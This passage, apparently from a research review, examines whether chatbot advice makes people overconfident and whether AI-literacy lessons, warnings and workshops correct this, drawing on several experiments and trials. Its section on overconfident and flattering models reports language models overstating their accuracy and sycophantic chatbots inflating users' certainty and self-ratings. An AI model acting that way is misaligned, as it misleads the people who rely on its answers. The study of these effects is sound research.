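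Even before chatbots existed, people overrated themselves when they had outside help. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found in a 2015 paper that searching the internet makes people overestimate how well they can explain things. Marcoccia and colleagues, who cite that paper, think the danger may be greater with chatbots, because a chatbot gives one decisive answer rather than turning up sources that disagree, as a search can.

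### Overconfident and flattering models

Experiments that change the model's output, instead of the label on it, show what the model adds to the error. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) first measured how well models judge their own accuracy. They generated yes-or-no reasoning problems that were unlikely to be in the training data, and asked five models for an answer and the probability that it was correct. All five overestimated their accuracy, by between 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5). The models' confidence was nearly the same even though their accuracy differed greatly. People who answered a sample of the same problems expected to get 70% right and got 66%, an overestimate of only 4 points.

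The models' stated confidence tracked their accuracy but overstated it. When the three best models claimed to be certain, they were right a little over 80% of the time, and so were people. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point fall in stated confidence went with a fall of about 25 points in accuracy, so answers they gave with 90% confidence were right perhaps 60% of the time. A user who takes "90%" at face value is reasoning sensibly from bad information, and even careful users could not correct the figure without data on the model's past performance.

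In a second experiment, people answered yes-or-no questions, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own answer and their confidence. Some also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. It also raised overconfidence, by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's confidence did not make people significantly more accurate than seeing the answer alone.

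This experiment comes closer than the others to separating the two causes. A bare yes or no, with no persuasive wording, produced more than half of the increase. That part seems to come from users failing to discount advice of unknown quality, although a model that declined to answer when in doubt might have prevented some of it. The remaining 3.4 points appeared only when the model stated its inflated confidence. These proportions apply only to the problems and models tested, and the models are now old. A long explanation might add more than a number does, given the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found.

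People who had been unsure of their first answer accounted for nearly all of the change. When they could see the model's confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. People who had been fairly sure hardly reacted. The worst advice came when the models' confidence was lower, between 80% and 90%. It didn't improve people's accuracy but still made them substantially more overconfident.

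Models can also inflate confidence through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025), 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots, some of which supported their views while others challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more certain and more extreme in their views, while those with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence.

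Both kinds of chatbot talked to the same kind of user, so the difference in certainty came from the model's behaviour. However, political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so greater certainty about them is not necessarily overconfidence. The higher self-ratings are better evidence of it, because a short chat about politics does not make anyone more intelligent. Users also play a part, since they preferred the agreeable chatbots and regarded them as unbiased.

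### How far the two causes can be separated

Labels and output can each change people's confidence when the other stays the same, so the user and the model both contribute to the error. Because the harm depends on the combination, it can't be divided into a fixed share for each. Even the most overconfident wording would not mislead a user who could always recognise a wrong answer, and a model would do little harm to a trusting user if its wording always matched its reliability.

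Users and models also influence each other over time. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of chatbot answers, so a model's assertive or flattering manner may reflect what users reward. A smooth interface, in turn, gives users little reason to probe. According to Aalto University, participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users usually asked once and accepted the result. A tool that asked users to explain their reasoning might change this habit.

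These experiments support a weaker reading of premise 1, that people tend to treat an answer from a machine as a reason to feel sure, even when it comes without argument or flattery. Changing only a model's wording would probably leave some of that tendency in place. None of the experiments supports the strong reading, that the fault lies in human judgment and the model merely triggers it.

### What more accurate models change

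Average overconfidence can shrink as models improve even if people's judgment does not improve, as the earlier example of users who accept every answer showed. In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave measured accuracy with both right and wrong advice, which allows a rough calculation of this effect. If the chatbot is right on a share *a* of the puzzles, participants with access to it should solve 31.5% + 39.5% × *a* of them. Their confidence was 77.0% and did not clearly depend on how many wrong answers the chatbot was set up to give. The calculation assumes that confidence stays at 77.0% whatever the chatbot's accuracy.

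overconfidence = 77.0 − (31.5 + 39.5 × *a*) = 45.5 − 39.5 × *a*

| Chatbot right on | Participants' accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of puzzles | 31.5% | 45.5 points |
| 50% | 51.3% | 25.7 points |
| 90% | 67.1% | 9.9 points |
| 100% | 71.0% | 6.0 points |
| No chatbot | 45.8% | 19.5 points |

A chatbot that is right on about 66% of the puzzles leaves people as overconfident as they would be alone. A less accurate one makes them more overconfident, and a more accurate one makes them less so. The calculation is crude, since people would probably use a better chatbot more often and trust it more. But it explains why overconfidence rose by more than 60 points in the film experiment, where the AI was nearly always wrong, and by only about 6 in Shaw and Nave's, where it was wrong half the time. How much overconfidence AI induces in an experiment depends heavily on how accurate the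 researchers make it. Premise 1 is therefore wrong about average overconfidence on any task where models have become reliable.

Better models still give some wrong answers, and people may be readier to believe those answers because the models are usually right. In Colombatto and Fleming's last experiment, an algorithm's good record made it seem more confident even after it stopped doing better than its rival. A chatbot that has been right about tax deadlines all week may likewise seem confident on a question it handles badly. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite research on automation in which people checked a machine less as they came to trust it.

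A chatbot's reliability also depends on the kind of question. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer contrasts asking for the population of London, which a chatbot can look up and report with well-founded confidence, with asking who will win the next Academy Awards. Getting better at the first kind of question does not guarantee getting better at the second, and users may not notice when they move from one to the other.

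Higher accuracy does not even guarantee better decisions. Sun and colleagues show this with a model in which people decide how much effort or money to stake on an answer. In a simple version, someone stakes an amount *s* on an answer that has probability *p* of being right. The stake pays off only if *p* exceeds a break-even level *b*, and larger stakes cost disproportionately more, so the expected payoff is *s*(*p* − *b*) − *s*²/2. A person who believes that the probability is *q* will choose *s* = *q* − *b*, and the payoff becomes:

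payoff = ½ × [(*p* − *b*)² − (*q* − *p*)²]

The first term rewards accuracy above the break-even level and the second penalises miscalibration. People in the experiment started with 66% accuracy and 70% confidence, which gives a payoff of 0.0010 if the break-even level is 60%. If advice with a confidence figure then raises accuracy to 72% but increases overconfidence from 4 points to 11.6, the payoff falls by about half, to roughly 0.0005, because people now stake far too much. With a break-even level of 50%, the same advice would leave them better off.

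## Whether people who know more about AI judge themselves better

Premise 2 of the argument for education is that teaching can correct overconfidence from AI advice. If that is true, people who already know a lot about AI should judge their AI-assisted work more accurately than people who know little. The best-known study found the opposite. Other studies found that people who know more are more cautious, which is sometimes useful and sometimes not. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count as AI literacy and how they measure it.

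### What AI literacy includes

Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse what dose of a drug to give a child. The nurse may know that language models sometimes invent figures, which is factual knowledge about AI. Asking the chatbot for its source and finding the dose in a reference book takes skill in prompting and checking. A nurse who realises they couldn't tell if the dose were wrong is using metacognition. Looking the dose up at the end of a night shift depends more on habit than knowledge, so even a nurse who could explain how chatbots work might not do it.

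Overestimating one's own score is mainly a failure of metacognition, which definitions of AI literacy tend to neglect. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) draws on a framework with four headings: knowing about AI, using it, evaluating and creating with it, and ethics. None covers how people monitor their own understanding.

The easiest way to measure AI literacy is to ask people to rate their own. A common questionnaire, SNAIL (Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy), has 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, object that self-ratings measure whether people believe they are competent. They instead wrote a 25-item knowledge test and had two chatbots produce another with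 17 items. Researchers can also observe what people do, such as whether they accept wrong advice. Clerc and colleagues found that self-reports did not predict behaviour.

Self-ratings are especially awkward in research on overconfidence, because someone who overrates themselves in general will probably overrate their knowledge of AI too. Let *K* be a person's real knowledge of AI and *S* a general tendency to overrate oneself. Suppose the two are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that knowledge really does reduce overestimation:

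self-rated literacy = *K* + *S*

overestimation = *S* − ½*K*

The correlation between self-rated literacy and overestimation is then ½ ÷ √(2 × 1.25), or about +0.32. People who rate their literacy highly tend to overestimate themselves more, even though real knowledge makes them overestimate less.

### Law school problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, with a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o beside them. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one prompt per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. Then they filled in the SNAIL questionnaire.

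On average, participants solved 13.0 problems and thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone solved 13.7, so they did slightly worse than they would have by copying all its answers. They thought ChatGPT alone would have solved about 18, so they may have overestimated their own scores largely because they overestimated the chatbot. They were also poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, and their discrimination score was 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

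People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21, and they scored no better. Those one standard deviation above average in self-rated understanding overestimated by roughly 0.8 of a problem more than the average participant. The other two parts of the questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical application, had no clear link with overestimation. But people who rated themselves highly on any part were more confident in their answers.

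A second study repeated the test with 452 people and offered extra pay for an accurate estimate. Among those who used ChatGPT, the correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.20. This time, people who rated their technical understanding highly were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That wording is too strong for a correlation that accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Participants also rated their own AI literacy, which the researchers list as a limitation.

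The headline of Hudson's *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* is also misleading. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of poor performers to overrate themselves most. In the first study, the 110 lowest scorers still overestimated their scores by 4.5 problems, and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7. The researchers could explain this gap in their statistical model by a general upward bias, so they concluded that the effect had disappeared, not reversed.

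### What the comparison groups show

In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues compared people who used AI with a norm group of 3,543 people who did not. Other researchers had given the norm group the same problems for a paper published in 2021. The second study had its own comparison group.

| Group | Problems solved | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm group, no AI | 9.5 | – | – |
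| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, no AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain from AI in the first study as three points and the overestimate as four, though both were about 3.5. The norm group is good evidence for the gain, because the second study's comparison group scored almost the same. In the researchers' model, ChatGPT users' upward bias was about twice the norm group's, but this is poor evidence that AI caused the overestimation, because other researchers had recruited the norm group years earlier and worded the question differently.

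In the second study, people overestimated their scores as much without AI as with it. ChatGPT raised their actual and estimated scores by about the same amount, so it did not cause the overconfidence. ChatGPT solved 68% of the law school problems, so this result fits the rough calculation from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, in which a chatbot that is right about 66% of the time leaves overconfidence unchanged.

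The remaining participants in the two groups may differ in diligence, because the researchers dropped 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI but only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too fast. They also did not give the literacy questionnaire to the group without AI, so they could not check whether people who rated their AI literacy highly would overestimate themselves just as much without ChatGPT. If so, the correlation would reflect general self-confidence.

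### A little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to think they understand it but not enough to see its limits. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. An algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

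The researchers combined people's familiarity with AI, their experience with it and their answers to two quiz questions into an index of AI background. The quiz counted for a fifth of the index because just 25 people answered both questions fully correctly. The table shows the researchers' model estimates of how often people changed their answers after advice from an algorithm.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
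|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The middle group changed its answers most, as predicted. But these figures combine changes towards right and wrong advice, so they can't show who relied on the algorithm appropriately. Horowitz and Kahn describe the people with the least background as slightly averse to algorithms because they switched only 20% of the time. By that standard, the people with the most background were more averse, since they switched only 16% of the time. The average index score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and few participants scored near the top, so the curve is least certain at that end.

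Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI in most of their seven studies and found that those who scored lower were generally keener to use it. For example, undergraduates with lower scores were more willing to use it for their assignments. The researchers think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. For tasks that don't seem to need such qualities, people with higher scores were keener. Most people expect those who know more about AI to be keener to use it whatever the task. All 36 executives whom the researchers surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

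People can be keen to use AI without being overconfident in its answers. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that advertising the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do. But in the underlying studies, people with lower AI literacy scores wanted to use AI even though they generally thought it less capable than people with higher scores did.

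### Bad advice about code

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether AI-literate people can tell good advice from bad. According to its protocol, participants with programming skills would write code for three tasks. After each attempt, they would see a solution from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and could revise their own. Copilot's advice on the second task would be bad for one group and good for the other. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice.

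weight of advice = distance from first to final code ÷ distance from first code to advice

A value of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The bad advice contained a typical AI error. Copilot had access to the participant's code but not the data file, so it generated plausible column names, some of which did not exist in the file. Someone who knows what Copilot has access to has a reason to doubt this answer, which is more useful than a general suspicion of AI.

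People with higher AI literacy took less advice, mostly but not only when it was bad. In signal detection terms, they seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, but also to have had a higher threshold for accepting advice. Leffrang and colleagues therefore describe the mistrust that comes with literacy as both beneficial and detrimental. The protocol also cites a 2021 study in which clinicians who called themselves unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely as others to align their treatment decisions with the AI's recommendations, though that alone does not show which group made better decisions.

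### How students use chatbots

Literacy may affect how people use AI more than how much they use it. Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university about using chatbots for academic writing and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Strategic | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | 30.4% |
| Dependent | 4.5% |

AI literacy predicted whether students were strategic users, who are deliberate and evaluate the output critically, or dependent users, who let the AI do their thinking. But how heavily students relied on AI depended on how useful they thought it was and how well they expected to do with it. If that is right, a course might make students use chatbots more carefully without reducing how much they use them, so a drop in use would be the wrong measure of its success.

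The evidence linking AI literacy to user type has two weaknesses. Only about 17 students were of the dependent type, which matters most for overconfidence. The literacy questionnaire also asked about evaluating AI output and about ethics, which overlap with the critical evaluation and academic principle that partly define a strategic user. The link may come partly from measuring the same thing twice.

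Experience with AI seems to offer little protection. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who routinely used generative AI reported less reflection on their own understanding, less desire to understand and less critical thinking. The link was strongest for reflection, which was 0.66 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in use. The link was similar for students with more and less experience of AI, and for those early and late in their degrees. Students who were more confident with computers used AI more and, through that, reported less reflection.

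This counts against the hope that people will grow out of uncritical use with experience. It does not show that knowledge is useless, because using chatbots for years is not the same as understanding them. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that handing work to a chatbot may be a rational response to courses that reward quick results. If so, lessons on chatbots' failures would not remove the reason for doing it.

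### Why these findings do not predict the effect of teaching

People who know a lot about AI mostly chose to learn about it, and they differ from others in ways that a course would not reproduce. A programmer may reject a chatbot's bad code because they understand code rather than because they understand AI. The protocol for the Copilot experiment therefore included programming ability as a control, but researchers can't measure every such difference.

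The same difficulty affects a more encouraging result. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn about working with AI. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers say they cannot prove that training was the reason. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The public sample came from nine countries and had done the task at least two years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

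The causation may also be reversed. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants about their AI literacy after they had solved 20 problems with ChatGPT. Those who overestimated their performance may have concluded that they were good with AI and rated their literacy higher. In the survey of science and engineering students, those who never much liked reflecting on their work may have turned to chatbots for that reason.

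A course can also teach things that the questionnaires do not measure. The correlation among ChatGPT users was strongest for self-rated technical understanding, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of a course in which students estimate their scores, see their real ones and try again. The correlation is therefore no evidence that AI courses backfire, though the cadets' results are no evidence that they work either.

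The caution of AI-literate people does not mean that teachers should try to make everyone cautious. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an account by the German research centre TRR 318 of work by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, describes two experiments in which people classified images with advice from an AI that gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

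## Trials that teach people how AI fails

Premise 2 of the argument for education is that teaching can correct overconfidence from AI advice. Correlations cannot show whether this is true, so researchers have to teach some people and not others, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Ideally, they would also ask people how sure they are of each answer and test them again months later. Existing trials do only some of this, and their teaching ranges from one sentence on a screen to 20 hours of classes.

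### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 pupils to read a text explaining that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of text. The text also described typical mistakes, with screenshots, and gave tips for using ChatGPT wisely. The other 17 read only its general introduction. The full text took an average of 4.3 minutes to read, and the introduction took 0.9 minutes.

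Everyone then attempted eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger pupils, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer and reasoning. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these relied on the claim that an object weighed −200 grams, so an attentive reader could have caught the error. For each puzzle, pupils could use ChatGPT's answer or pick one of four others.

Pupils who read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The text therefore mainly made pupils reject good advice more often.

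These group averages give a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.73 for the control group and 0.37 for the pupils who read the full text. The acceptance threshold (c) rose from about −0.51 to −0.15. The evidence that pupils became warier is stronger than the evidence that they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the text had raised their threshold by that amount without changing their discrimination, they would have accepted about 70% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones. They actually accepted 63% and 49%, but differences of about seven points are weak evidence in groups this small. Based on the published averages and spreads, the text could have reduced overreliance by as much as 27 points or increased it by as much as 13.

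Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made pupils warier of ChatGPT in general, because overreliance should then have fallen too. But overreliance did fall by seven points, and a trial with 36 people is too small to distinguish a fall of that size from no change.

The extra wariness probably lowered pupils' scores. Those who declined ChatGPT's answer could no longer choose it, so rejecting a right answer always meant getting the puzzle wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer seldom helped, because pupils then solved only 22 of 69 puzzles (32%), when guessing would have solved 25%. If both groups solved puzzles at that rate after rejecting a wrong answer, the pupils who read the full text got about 3.2 of the eight right and the control group about 3.8. In the invented example, Lesson A's stories about AI mistakes lowered the user's score in the same way.

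Pupils who took longer to decide about the AI's answers accepted fewer of them, whether the answers were right or wrong. Puppart and Aru interpret the lower acceptance of wrong answers as a benefit of slow, analytical thinking, but perhaps pupils who doubted an answer simply took longer to decide.

After each puzzle, pupils rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that their answer was correct. The average was 3.58 among pupils who read the full text and 3.67 in the control group, which is not a clear difference. These ratings cannot be compared directly with accuracy, so the trial does not show whether the pupils were overconfident. But there is no sign that the text improved their calibration, since confidence was about the same in both groups while accuracy was probably lower among pupils who read the text.

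Pupils who read the full text felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly so about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that the pupils already knew about the limitations. If so, telling teenagers that chatbots make mistakes may add little to what they already believe.

Two earlier experiments had more encouraging results, according to Puppart and Aru. Chiang and Yin reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice after reading a short text warning that the AI performed worse on data unlike its training data. Morrill and Noetel found in 2023 that a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance, as expected if people get better at telling good advice from bad. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot. The content of the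 lesson may also matter, because Chiang and Yin's text described when the AI was likely to fail, which gave readers who could recognise those conditions a reason to reject some advice and keep the rest.

### Warnings about the risk of error

A warning is easier to provide than a text, and a school, an employer or a provider can give one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with a made-up medical task. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for 60 pictures. It was right about 50 and wrong about all ten that had one particular mixture of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

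In Experiment 1, 175 students were split into three groups: one learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, one that 80% were correct, and one nothing about its accuracy. In Experiment 2, half of 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

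| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

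In Experiment 1, the only clear difference was between the students who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the pictures with AI advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the students who read "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct".

The general warning roughly halved errors in Experiment 2, but in Experiment 3 it made no clear difference while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, the error rate was 15% among people who had read the warning and 24% among those who had not, but this difference was not significant. Vicente and Matute still see a benefit at that stage, because people without a warning made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, whereas people with a warning did not. That is a weak argument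 because it doesn't directly compare people who read the warning with people who did not.

The warnings did not make people noticeably worse on pictures that the AI got right. Discrimination (d′) between the pictures it got wrong and the mirror-image mixture that it got right rose from about 2.2 to 2.6 with "20% wrong" in Experiment 1 and from 2.1 to 2.5 with the general warning in Experiment 2. In Experiment 3 it fell from 2.3 to 2.1. The two gains are limited evidence that warnings help in ordinary chatbot use, because people who worked alone made few errors, so participants could safely ignore the AI and look at the picture. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar legal rule cannot rely on their own judgment in the same way.

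Participants' beliefs about the AI did not explain who followed it. People can know fairly accurately how often an AI fails and still not check whether it is failing now. The AI's true error rate was about 17%. In Experiment 1, students who had read nothing about its accuracy made the closest estimate, 22%, yet they copied its mistakes most often. Those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. In Experiment 3, more than 80% of the people who had the AI's help reported noticing errors in its recommendations, whether or not they had read the warning.

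Another way to teach caution is to tell people which questions not to ask a chatbot. In 2025, Australian researchers reported a trial of this approach in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, analysing answers from 592 adults without a university education who had recently used ChatGPT. Some saw an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 to 5. For risky questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation, the average was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. The groups did not differ on less risky questions.

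The materials therefore taught people to distinguish between kinds of question, not only to be warier in general. People can make this distinction before they see an answer and without knowing the subject. But the researchers measured intentions, which people may not act on when they are worried. The materials also lowered trust in ChatGPT's responses, which would be an improvement only if participants had trusted ChatGPT too much.

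### Workshops with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong or incomplete, and discussed common faults in chatbots' answers. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and if necessary rewrote the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

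Two days later, pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. None of the problems had come up in the workshop. Each came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Three of the prompts contained the information the chatbot needed, and three left out something important, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely. Nobody told the pupils that the prompts differed in this way.

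Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. For good prompts the figures were 74.4% and 79.2%, which is not a clear difference. After accepting a weak prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been good. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 10.3 in the control group.

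The group averages allow a comparison with the Estonian text. In the French trial, "right" means a good prompt and "wrong" means a weak one, so the figures measure how well pupils recognised weak prompts, not false answers.

| Trial | Group | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, answers | Control | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Puppart and Aru, answers | Full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
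| Clerc and colleagues, prompts | Control | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Clerc and colleagues, prompts | Workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

Both lessons made pupils more selective, by similar amounts. Discrimination fell in the Estonian trial and rose in the French one, but neither change is well established. When Clerc and colleagues calculated d′ for each pupil separately, the averages were 0.28 without the workshop and 0.53 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found no clear evidence that the workshop affected weak prompts more than good ones. They suggest that it mainly got pupils to act on their doubts. The strongest result, an increase in follow-up questions, fits that view.

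The trial was also not randomised. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability or in how well their teachers had taught them. The analysis accounted for each pupil giving several answers but not for pupils being grouped in classes, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The analysis included only 116 of the 162 pupils who took part at first. The researchers dropped 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 who did not finish all six problems. Control pupils only had to attend the test, so those who missed it were probably never counted, and the 27 absences may therefore matter less. The unfinished problems are more worrying, since the workshop may have influenced who finished. With 76 pupils left in one group and 40 in the other, a few missing pupils could change the small difference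 in scores.

A larger trial in China has a better design for measuring discrimination, but its results are not yet public. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, registered a study of 480 vocational students in 24 classes in Chongqing. A computer randomly assigned each class to receive AI access, training in a decision procedure called TRACE, both, or neither. All the students worked on career decisions in four weekly 45-minute sessions. TRACE students learned to define the decision, review the evidence, compare alternatives, weigh the criteria, and act and then update. They got full prompts for each step at first and fewer each week.

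After the prompts had been withdrawn, students who had used AI judged ten pieces of stored advice. Some were correct, and each of the others contained a factual error, overlooked a constraint, conflicted with the values at stake or rested on too little information. To score on an item, students had to respond to the advice suitably, reach a sound final judgement and explain themselves adequately, so a student who rejected everything would do badly. In another test, students made decisions without AI. Its scoring closely follows the steps of TRACE, so a high score might only mean that they had learned the procedure.

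Xiong registered the trial on August 30, 2026, after collecting all the data, so outsiders must rely on Xiong's statement that the main outcomes were fixed in advance. Dropout also differed between groups, with 114 of the 120 students who had AI and TRACE taking the stored-advice test, but only 103 of the 120 who had AI alone. If the missing students were the least motivated, the comparison will understate TRACE's effect.

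### Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course

A group led by the Pakistani computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi has run several trials with doctors who had taken a much longer course. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* in 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half saw its real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups consulted the AI.

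Three doctors graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians whose recommendations had no inserted errors scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations had errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group without errors and 76.1% in the group with them.

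Bad advice can therefore still mislead doctors after twenty hours of training. But we can't tell how much the training helped, because the trial had no untrained group. If untrained doctors lose 25 points when half the cases carry wrong advice, the course prevented almost half of the harm, but if they also lose 14 points, it prevented none. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, and then to see altered or unaltered advice.

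All 58 physicians in the group's earlier trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial measured the benefit of access to AI among trained doctors, not the benefit of training. According to LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, physicians with GPT-4o scored 71% and those with conventional online resources scored 43%. People can easily misread this result as evidence that training works, because the preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, presents the trial as a test of whether training leads to better diagnoses when doctors have a language model.

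LUMS nevertheless concludes that access alone is not enough and that training in critical evaluation is essential. That may be right, but the trial provides no evidence for it, because no one in it had access without training. If anything, another finding complicates the case for the course. GPT-4o alone outscored the trained physicians who used it, although the physicians did better in 31% of cases, where the AI seems to have missed warning signs or details of the patient's circumstances. Physicians who could recognise those cases and follow the AI in the rest would have outscored GPT-4o alone, but the training had not taught them to do this well enough.

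The group then tried adding signals to the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians who had taken the course judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. This gain came from a change to the interface, on top of whatever the course had taught them.

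### Feedback on answers

A course about AI doesn't help people who put too much weight on their own knowledge, as Agarwal and colleagues' participants did. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this kind of mistake in *Are You Really Sure?*. Participants guessed people's income levels from short profiles and stated their confidence.

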